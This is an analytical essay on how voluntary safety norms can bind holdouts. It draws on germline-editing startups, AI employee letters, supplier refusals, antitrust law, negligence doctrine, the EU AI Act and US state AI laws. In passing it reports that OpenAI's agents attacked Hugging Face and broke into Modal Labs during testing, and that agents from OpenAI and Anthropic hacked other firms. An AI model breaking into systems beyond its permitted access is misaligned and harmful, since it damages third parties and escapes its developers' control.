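In May 2025 three organisations that represent researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy, including the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Within three months the entrepreneur Cathy Tie had announced a company to pursue such editing. She told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do the work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". Stein (2025) reported that He Jiankui, by then out of prison, had also vowed to resume his work. Tie, who had briefly been married to him, said he had nothing to do with her company.

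That company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after what Tie called a conflict between its founders, and she started another, Origin Genomics (Undark (2026)). By September it was testing its methods on cells in New York, according to Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*. A competitor, Preventive, promises to publish its findings and hold no clinical trials until it has shown the technology is safe (Business Standard (2025)). Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reported in June that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage in the laboratory.

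Both companies can do this kind of research without breaking the proposed moratorium, which concerns editing that could lead to a child. But their founders don't accept that the field should wait ten years whatever the results. US law is a firmer obstacle. Since 2015, Congress has used its annual spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of edited embryos intended for pregnancy. Some observers told NPR that the Trump administration's liking for deregulation could change the rules. If it did, the call for a moratorium would have to restrain companies without the help of this legal restriction.

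Social disapproval does not look strong enough for that. In April 2026 the Hastings Center, a leading bioethics institute, invited Tie to debate embryo editing with a Harvard law professor. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* objected that the invitation lent her credibility, and quoted her as pleased that such a young company had been given such a platform. Debating an opponent is normal for ethicists, but it also means that a founder who rejects the norm can gain standing from the people who defend it.

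### AI staff as a check on their employer

AI engineers have no equivalent of the NIH above them, but their employers need them. This was clearest in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman for not being consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The staff had enough power to overturn a decision at the top of a frontier developer, but on that occasion they used it against the body that was supposed to supervise the chief executive.

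Employees have also refused work on principle. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, but the Pentagon found other contractors, including Palantir, so the protest changed what one company did without stopping the project. Google later reversed course, dropping its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in 2025. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a later protest, in which nearly a thousand employees urged the two companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time for an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

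Resigning can draw attention to a problem, but it also leaves the company with one fewer internal critic. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, left in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic. If enough people follow that path, they make an already careful company more careful and leave their old one less so.

An employee who stays can report what is happening, provided someone will listen and the law protects the employee. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped this practice after the terms became public. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of AI companies pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal conduct, but no law yet covered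 many of the risks that worried them. This gap is a particular problem at a developer that refuses voluntary commitments, because it breaks neither a law nor a promise when it skips a test. A California statute that took effect in January 2026 narrows the gap by protecting certain safety staff at frontier developers when they report a catastrophic danger.

#### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest collective statement by AI staff so far, a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, in which its agents also broke into a second company, Modal Labs (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). The letter's signatories warned that automated AI research could run beyond human understanding or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop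 tools for deliberately pacing that research. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026)) and 1,273 two days later (Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026)).

Berg and his colleagues had asked scientists to put off particular experiments, but the AI staff who signed asked only for the means to slow down later and did not promise to stop anything. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Asking for so little probably helped to attract signatures. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted how much the signatories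 disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good if done carelessly, while John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms themselves. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wrote that the risks were too serious "to be left to voluntary industry commitments alone".

It is hard to assess whether the letter works as a check on employers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, so their staff did not defy them by signing. Meta is a better test. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed along with dozens of colleagues, and in September Mark Zuckerberg still rejected a coordinated slowdown. His position doesn't strictly contradict the letter, since someone can want the tools without wanting to use them yet, but there is no sign that his employees' signatures influenced him. About a quarter of the first day's signatories stayed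 anonymous, according to the count in a copy of the list preserved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Some of them may have worried about how their employers would react.

#### Whom a refuser can hire

Signing rates varied widely between companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by thezvi, quotes rates of 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI laboratory, based on approximate headcounts from LinkedIn. The post called SpaceX, which owns xAI, the one conspicuous absentee, although Le360 later listed xAI among the signatories' employers. Anthropic's high rate is unsurprising, since it has for years recruited people who worry about AI. The figures fit a pattern in which staff who share a norm gather at companies that already respect it, and are scarcest where their refusal would matter most.

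This selection problem limits what a refusal to work can achieve. Suppose that 2,000 people could run part of a frontier training project, and that a refuser needs 100 of them. If 80% decline on principle, 400 are still available. The refuser runs short only if more than 95% decline. Judging by the letter, support for pacing is far below that level. At the three companies in the LinkedIn comparison, 1,095 people had signed and about 25,000 had not. Many of the others may have agreed without signing, and the signatories included unusually many senior researchers, whom a refuser would find harder to replace. Their refusal could plausibly delay a project even if it could not stop it.

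A developer that refuses to join and hires only people comfortable with its methods also has fewer employees who would see a danger as something to report. For example, He Jiankui's colleagues in the laboratory helped him, while his critics all worked elsewhere.

The staff's bargaining power may also be shrinking. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote in a comment on the letter that the models do more of the work every month, including the design and analysis of experiments. If that continues, a developer that refuses to join will need fewer people to agree to build a frontier model, though it will still need the chips.

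## Refusal to supply and the limits set by competition law

A frontier developer that ignores its critics may still depend on other companies for chips, data centres, app stores and payments. Refusal to supply is a supplier's decision not to sell a needed input or service to a particular party. It can restrain even a developer that does not care about its reputation and whose staff do not object, if enough suppliers are willing to lose the business and the developer has no good substitute. Competition law generally allows a supplier to refuse on its own, but often forbids suppliers from agreeing with each other to refuse.

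### What suppliers could withhold

| Input | Supply in 2026 | Who would have to act | What the refuser could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia sells most AI chips; TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced ones | Nvidia, or TSMC for almost every brand | Chips from AMD, Google, Amazon or Huawei; chips it already owns |
| Cloud capacity | Amazon, Microsoft and Google have roughly 60% of the market | All three, plus Oracle and specialists such as CoreWeave | Its own data centres; smaller or foreign providers |
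| App distribution | Apple and Google run the main stores for nearly all smartphones outside China | Both | A website; direct sales to businesses; open weights |
| Payment services | Visa and Mastercard carry most card payments in the US and Europe | Both, or the banks that connect merchants to them | Bank transfers, advertising, investors' money |
| Insurance | Many insurers, but few that can carry very large risks | Most of the large ones | Its own capital, or no cover |

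Chips are the strongest of these levers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a competition law paper from the Center for Law & AI Risk, cites descriptions of TSMC as a "near monopoly" and of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines TSMC uses, as close to a total monopoly. But Nvidia would lose a very large customer if it refused to supply the developer, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes a slowdown. TSMC could close off more of the market because it also makes chips for Nvidia's main rivals, though it would have to know who would use the chips it makes for other companies. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so a cut-off would probably delay the developer's next generation of models more than it affected the current one.

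The large cloud companies all develop AI models or have invested heavily in companies that do. They might be glad to see a competitor lose access to its data centre, which is a reason to be suspicious of any safety argument they gave for cutting it off. A refuser such as Meta, which has its own data centres, has much less to fear from them than a start-up does.

In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Google and Apple removed the American social network Parler from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it, all within about three days. Parler went offline, found a smaller host and was back after five weeks. Apple readmitted the app that spring, once Parler had accepted stricter moderation in the iPhone version. A frontier AI developer would find it harder to switch hosts, because few have tens of thousands of suitable chips to spare.

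Card companies have also changed a business's conduct. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments on the pornography site Pornhub after the *New York Times* described videos of sexual abuse there. Within days the site removed everything that unverified users had uploaded, which was most of its library. The same threat would put pressure on an AI company that depends on monthly subscriptions. It would matter less to one that invoices large businesses, and hardly at all to one supported by a profitable advertising business.

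Insurance worked for American nuclear operators because the law required them to carry it. Frontier AI developers face no comparable requirement to insure against a catastrophe, so they can go without. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies, but such an exclusion applies to careful and careless companies alike. Insurers would put pressure on a developer that refuses to join only if they covered developers with good audits and turned away the rest, and if customers or lenders insisted on the cover.

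### The Hollywood Production Code

For about twenty years, American film studios made it difficult for anyone to release a film without their approval. They had adopted a code of moral rules in 1930, under pressure from religious groups and government censors, but often ignored it. In 1934 their trade association set up an office under Joseph Breen to review scripts and finished films. Members agreed not to release any film without the office's seal, and faced a $25,000 fine if they did.

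The seal mattered to outsiders because a film without one had little chance of getting into the first-run cinemas that the major studios owned or part-owned, where new films opened and earned much of their money. Five studios (Paramount, Warner Bros., RKO, Twentieth Century-Fox and Loew's, the parent of MGM) had interests in only about 17% of American cinemas, but in at least 70% of the first-run cinemas in cities of more than 100,000 people.

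Howard Hughes succeeded without the association's seal even before the studios had lost any cinemas. The association withdrew the seal from his western *The Outlaw* in 1946 because of the film's advertising. Hughes sued under the antitrust laws and failed to get an injunction, but the film still drew large audiences in independent cinemas. Few other producers, however, had as much money or such a notorious film.

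In May 1948 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Paramount Pictures* that the studios had illegally restrained trade in distributing and showing films. The case was about prices and booking practices, not morals. The Court sent the question of cinema ownership back to a lower court, and the five studios that owned cinemas separated from them between 1950 and 1959.

The next serious challenge came in 1953, when Breen's office refused a seal to *The Moon Is Blue*, Otto Preminger's comedy about an attempted seduction. United Artists, which had no major cinema chain to protect, released the film without a seal. By then four of the five big studios had given up their cinemas, and some of the newly independent chains booked it. The film earned its distributor about $3.5 million, a good result for the time, although the Catholic Legion of Decency condemned it and three states banned it. In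 1955 United Artists released *The Man with the Golden Arm*, about a heroin addict, also without a seal. The association relaxed its rules on drugs the following year.

The loss of the cinemas probably explains much of what happened in 1953. A chain that no longer belonged to a studio had no reason to turn away a profitable film on the studios' behalf. The loss explains much less of the code's final collapse in 1968, when the association replaced it with age ratings. The big studios kept submitting their films for most of the twenty years after the ruling, although they no longer had the cinemas to enforce the rules on anyone else. Even before the ruling, *The Outlaw* had shown that a film could succeed without a seal. And Loew's, the last studio owner to give up its cinemas, agreed to show *The Man with the Golden Arm* while it still had them.

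Weekly cinema attendance also roughly halved between 1946 and 1953 as Americans bought televisions, so cinema owners badly needed films that people could not see at home. In 1952 the Supreme Court extended free-speech protection to films, which weakened the official censorship that the studios had adopted the code to avoid. These pressures overlapped too much for anyone to reliably measure how much each contributed.

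Among AI companies, Google comes closest to the old studios' position because it develops frontier models, designs chips, rents out cloud capacity and runs an app store. But no group of signatories controls the supply of chips as the five studios controlled first-run cinemas. That may be for the best, because the studios' control let them enforce a code that banned depictions of relationships between black and white people and much else unrelated to protecting anyone. A producer who objected could not appeal to a court or legislature.

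### Browsers and certificate issuers

Refusal works much faster when a few companies control the only way to reach the public. A website proves its identity with a digital certificate, which is useless unless browsers trust the company that issued it. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla each decide which issuers to trust. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and created false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. The browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days of the discovery, and it was bankrupt within a month.

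Browser makers have acted against large certificate issuers too. In 2017, Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop accepting existing certificates from Symantec, one of the largest issuers in the world, because Symantec had issued some of them improperly. Symantec sold its certificate business that year. Entrust sold its own after Google and Mozilla acted against it in 2024.

A browser maker loses almost no revenue by dropping a certificate issuer, and it has good evidence to act on because public logs record the certificates each issuer creates. Chrome has about two thirds of the world's browser users, so Google can drop an issuer without anyone's agreement. A chip maker that cut off an AI developer would lose billions of dollars, and it might never learn what a customer was training. Even browser makers can't always shut an issuer out. When sanctions cut some Russian websites off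 from foreign issuers in 2022, the Russian government set up its own issuer, and the Russian company Yandex made a browser that accepts its certificates.

### Execution drugs

The American Medical Association has said since 1980 that medical ethics forbids doctors to take part in executions, but states have still found doctors willing to do it. North Carolina's medical board threatened to discipline any who took part, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2009 that the board had no power to do so.

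Drug companies had more effect by restricting the supply of drugs used in executions. In January 2011 Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped producing it. The company had planned to make the drug in Italy, but the authorities there wanted a guarantee that none would be used in executions. Later that year the Danish company Lundbeck restricted sales of a substitute, pentobarbital. By 2016, when Pfizer tightened its own controls, no approved manufacturer was openly selling drugs for executions.

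The states looked for substitutes. Some switched to other drugs or bought from small pharmacies that mix drugs to order. Some also passed laws to keep the suppliers' names secret. Alabama carried out an execution with nitrogen gas in 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in 2025. Executions fell from 43 in 2011 to 20 in 2016, although courts were also imposing fewer death sentences and blocking some executions for other reasons. The country again carried out more than 40 executions in 2025.

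So the companies succeeded where the ethics code had failed, but they mainly caused delay. They also pushed states towards methods that nobody had properly tested. An AI developer that lost a reputable cloud provider might likewise move to one that has weaker security and asks fewer questions, which would make its model easier to steal.

### DNA synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order have tried to refuse dangerous customers even though no general law requires them to. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, check who their customers are and whether the DNA ordered matches that of a dangerous organism. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. Other companies screen less or not at all, which saves them time and money.

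A commitment that covers 80% of the market gives much less than 80% protection, because a customer turned away by one company can try another. Someone placing a single small order needs only one willing seller, so the few companies outside the commitment matter out of proportion to their market share.

Frontier training is different because it takes an enormous number of chips. Suppose that suppliers of 80% of the world's AI chips refused to sell to a developer that needed 5% of world output. The developer would have to obtain a quarter of everything the other suppliers made, probably at a higher price and after a long wait. Partial refusal could therefore delay a frontier developer, even though it barely inconveniences someone placing a small order for DNA. It would do little to restrain a developer that needed only enough computing power to modify a model with public weights.

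### One supplier's decision and a group boycott

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, all of which require at least two parties. If Nvidia decided on its own to sell only to developers with an outside auditor, it would ordinarily be within its rights, as the Supreme Court recognised for manufacturers in *United States v. Colgate* (1919).

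A dominant company has to be more careful, because Section 2 of the Sherman Act also forbids it to obtain or keep a monopoly by improper means. Google would have more trouble defending a decision to withdraw cloud services from a competing AI developer than Nvidia would have defending a decision to turn away a customer. American courts still give even dominant companies a lot of freedom to choose whom they deal with, though European law gives them less.

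The legal position changes when companies agree with one another to refuse supply. The leading case, *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), has some parallels with AI. American law gave dress designs little protection from copying, so a guild of dressmakers and textile companies protected them privately. Its members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. Some 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, many because they feared losing supplies. The guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, ran tribunals to hear disputes and fined members that sold to blacklisted shops. Its members sold more than 60% of the more expensive dresses, those with a wholesale price of $10.75 or more.

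The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the guild to stop, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order. The guild had argued that copying was wrong and harmed the industry. The Court replied that the boycott would be unjustified even if copying were illegal, and objected that the guild had become an "extra-governmental agency" with its own rules and punishments. An alliance of AI developers that inspected outsiders and cut off those that failed would look rather like the guild.

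Later courts have been somewhat more flexible. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a cooperative's expulsion of a member was not automatically illegal. It reserved automatic illegality mainly for boycotts by companies with market power or exclusive access to something their target needs to compete. Advanced chips fit that description well, so a boycott of an AI developer would be harder to defend the more effective it was likely to be.

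Suppliers can still reach the same decision separately. Parler claimed that Amazon had conspired with Twitter to destroy it, but a federal judge denied Parler an injunction and called the evidence "dwindlingly slight". Separate refusals would be harder to defend if the suppliers had first discussed the developer in private. The companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to meet regularly to discuss standards. If several of them stopped dealing with the same developer soon after such a meeting, the developer's lawyers would certainly seek the minutes to look for evidence of an agreement.

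Signatories may lawfully lobby the government together for a rule that binds the refuser. They do not need an exemption from competition law to do this, and officials rather than competitors would decide what the refuser must do.

### A joint pause under the Sherman Act

An agreement among signatories to stop development raises a related problem, even if it contains no threat to outsiders. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, or "per se", including agreements between competitors to restrict output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a coordinated pause takes this form, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

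Safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and an industry could not exempt itself by arguing the opposite. Felstead thinks a court might be more generous to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had bought nothing from them. But a company's lawyers can't count on that, and would have to expect years of litigation, claims for three times the actual damage, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, whom a friendly federal government could not stop.

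The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and others stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The scheme has four versions.

| Version | What commits a developer to pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing but public pressure | Low, if each company really decides alone |
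| Pausing agreement | A contract with its competitors | High; a court might condemn it automatically |
| Mutual auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that tests every developer | Uncertain; one company's failed test would still stop its rivals |
| Legal requirement | A statute or regulation | None for obeying it |

The obvious way to make a pause credible is to write down what triggers it, who checks compliance and what happens to a company that cheats. Each of these provisions is also evidence of an agreement between competitors. A clause that cut off supplies to developers outside the pact would increase the legal risk by adding a group boycott to a restriction of output.

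OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a careful rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. This promise could raise the same difficulty. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but Felstead notes that it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and the two would then have an agreement.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which sells the Grok model, in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed the essay, and that slower progress would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down alone,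 or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

The claim's obvious weakness is that public support for an idea is not a commitment to carry it out, and the companies kept releasing models. Still, the lawsuit shows that the fear of litigation is realistic. If the endorsements had led to a signed agreement with dates and penalties, the plaintiffs would have had a much stronger case.

### Whether safety deserves an exemption

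Amodei's essay had already asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI could start work without waiting for an exemption. Both positions are defensible, because the two men may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies can probably share test methods and accident reports under existing law, but an agreement about when to stop training is legally much riskier.

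Supporters of an exemption worry most about useful cooperation that companies never attempt. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favours restrained antitrust enforcement, made this argument to the American competition agencies. It cited a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released. Testing before release would catch more problems in time to fix them. Legal caution may have limited the exercise, though each company also had commercial reasons to hide its unreleased work from a rival.

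Congress has relaxed competition law to allow cooperation before. A 1993 law on joint research limits damages to the actual harm for companies that notify the authorities, and requires courts to judge their projects under the rule of reason. But it excludes many restrictions on output, so Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that are short, open to review and tied to a specific danger. A 2015 law goes further and exempts companies that share information about cybersecurity threats.

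The current bill, introduced in the Senate on 23 July (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026), follows the cybersecurity model. It would let developers share information and help one another against risks such as the theft of American models by foreign adversaries. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support it as a way to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and would bear the burden of proof (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager*, 2026). Price-fixing, monopolisation and boycotts would remain illegal, so even if the bill passes, signatories could not use it to jointly cut off a developer that refuses to join.

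Opponents of an antitrust exemption fear that large companies would use safety as an excuse to protect themselves from competition. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said in September that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Regulations can keep new competitors out, and an exemption could let established companies agree to compete less with each other. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao called the industry's request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

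By October the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported. The administration called the request "moat-digging". Some senators had been more receptive to a smaller request, and at one stage earlier in the year had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

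Guidance from the FTC and the Justice Department might help without a new law. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000, without replacing them. They opened an inquiry into new ones on 23 February 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026). The FTC invited comment on topics including "conditional dealing with competitors", which might cover a policy of supplying only rivals that meet a safety standard. The agencies extended the comment deadline from April to 21 May (Pillsbury). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, asked in its submission for guidance specifically on AI safety and security.

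The agencies were still working on the guidelines in July, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) noted. In mid-November, the antitrust experts in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still asking for guidance on safety cooperation. Almost none of them wanted Congress to write a special exemption. One recalled a "long history" of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the *Professional Engineers* decision might prevent the agencies from weighing safety against lost competition.

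In the meantime, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. According to ProMarket, the department answered such requests quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to collaborate on protective equipment. A favourable letter makes a federal case unlikely but doesn't rule one out, and it can't stop a private lawsuit. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also believes existing procedures leave more room for joint safety work than one would think from the argument over a waiver (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

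Miller is probably right about shared tests and warnings, and a narrow exemption for those would carry little danger of collusion. Exempting a joint pause is harder to justify, because the companies would decide how much to compete with one another, and exempting a boycott is harder still, because they would decide who may compete at all. A statute requiring every developer to stop at the same threshold would avoid both problems, since companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring, and a developer that had refused voluntary commitments would have to obey it too.

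## Legal duties and licences that apply without consent

Anyone injured by an AI model can sue its developer, whether or not the developer has signed a pledge. In a negligence case, an American court asks whether the developer took reasonable care. Industry practice is one piece of evidence about the standard of care, the level of caution the court expects. A voluntary norm can therefore become a duty for companies that never agreed to it. If most frontier developers pay for outside tests before a release, a developer that skipped them will have to persuade a jury that it still took reasonable care.

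New York's highest court applied this reasoning in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982). A glass shower door had shattered and badly cut a tenant. His landlord had never promised to fit safety glass, but witnesses testified that landlords had commonly used it for years. The court held that a jury could treat the practice as evidence of negligence if it also found the practice reasonable.

A court can hold a company liable even if it followed common practice in its industry. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) concerned two tugs that lost coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so their crews missed the warnings that sent other tugs into shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a cheap and useful device. By the same logic, AI developers can't avoid liability by all taking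 equally few precautions.

Under a test Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a firm is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. Suppose an outside audit costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a $20 billion accident by one in a thousand. The audit prevents $20 million of harm on average, so a developer that skips it is negligent. But if the developer has only $4 billion to lose, the audit saves it just $4 million on average, which is less than the price, so the threat of a lawsuit won't make it buy one.

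A plaintiff may also struggle to prove what the common practice is. Courts give more weight to what companies do than to what they sign, and Wang and colleagues found evidence of compliance with only about half of what signatories had promised the White House. A non-signatory with weak security could point out that most of its rivals had disclosed little about their own. European rules may eventually provide a clearer benchmark. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) suggested that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, as a minimum standard, might indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide.

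The victim also has to show that the missing precaution would have prevented the injury, which is difficult if a criminal used the model to cause it.

Deception law doesn't apply to a developer that refuses to sign a pledge and has made no claims about its safety practices, because it has misled nobody. Signing therefore increases a company's legal risk without changing the refusing developer's, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against it.

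### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), all providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

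The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, is one way to show compliance with the Act. The European Commission lists 21 full signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

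Meta refused the whole Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act (Kroet, 2025). A company can reasonably object to a code that goes beyond the law, but Meta could have accepted the safety chapter alone, as xAI did.

Refusing the Code changes how Meta has to prove its compliance, but not what the Act requires of it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider outside the Code must report the measures it has taken and explain why they are enough, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, knows less about how the provider works. Refusal therefore adds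 a modest burden, which signatories would also face if they withdrew, as they can at any time.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, test models, require a provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a large company, 3% is about eleven days' revenue, so the power to take a model off the European market is probably the stronger threat.

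The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) put the number of recipients at more than 30. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, concluded that the office expects each of them to have signed the Code or to have complied with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the Code is becoming the standard even for companies that rejected it.

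OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies under the closest scrutiny, are both signatories. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) cited a report that the AI Office was investigating them because their agents had hacked other firms, and noted that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered such incidents. Coverage is uncertain because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what had changed since.

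Enforcement has other weaknesses. The AI Office has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in the same newsletter, pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. It urged the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has also postponed most of the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not its rules for general-purpose models.

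Meta might also reduce its legal duties by publishing the weights of its new model, though probably not by much. Open models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but the exemption excludes models with systemic risk, which probably includes any model that competes with the best. In October, Meta hadn't said whether it would publish the weights (Constantin 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

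### State laws and the threat of pre-emption

In the United States, the statutes that bind frontier developers without their consent are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A company covered by the law must now have a framework even if it ignored the Seoul commitments.

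However, SB 53 lets the company choose what goes into the framework. The company must describe its risk thresholds and how it takes account of industry best practice, but the state neither sets the thresholds nor approves the model. The law is therefore better at enforcing a developer's commitments than at ensuring they are demanding.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Illinois passed its own transparency law in 2026.

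| Law | Developers with the main duties | Can officials block a release? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All providers in the EU market; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Yes, in serious cases | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | No | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

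In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $1 million in revenue about every 20 minutes. The state penalties alone are too small to deter a developer of that size, though a public finding that it had broken the law could hurt it in court and with customers.

The Trump administration wants to replace state laws like these with a single federal policy. In December 2025 the president signed an order that directs the Attorney General to challenge state AI laws in court and ties some federal funding to the states' conduct (Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025)). The order also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by March 2026. Jenner & Block expected California and Colorado to be the most likely targets (*Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*).

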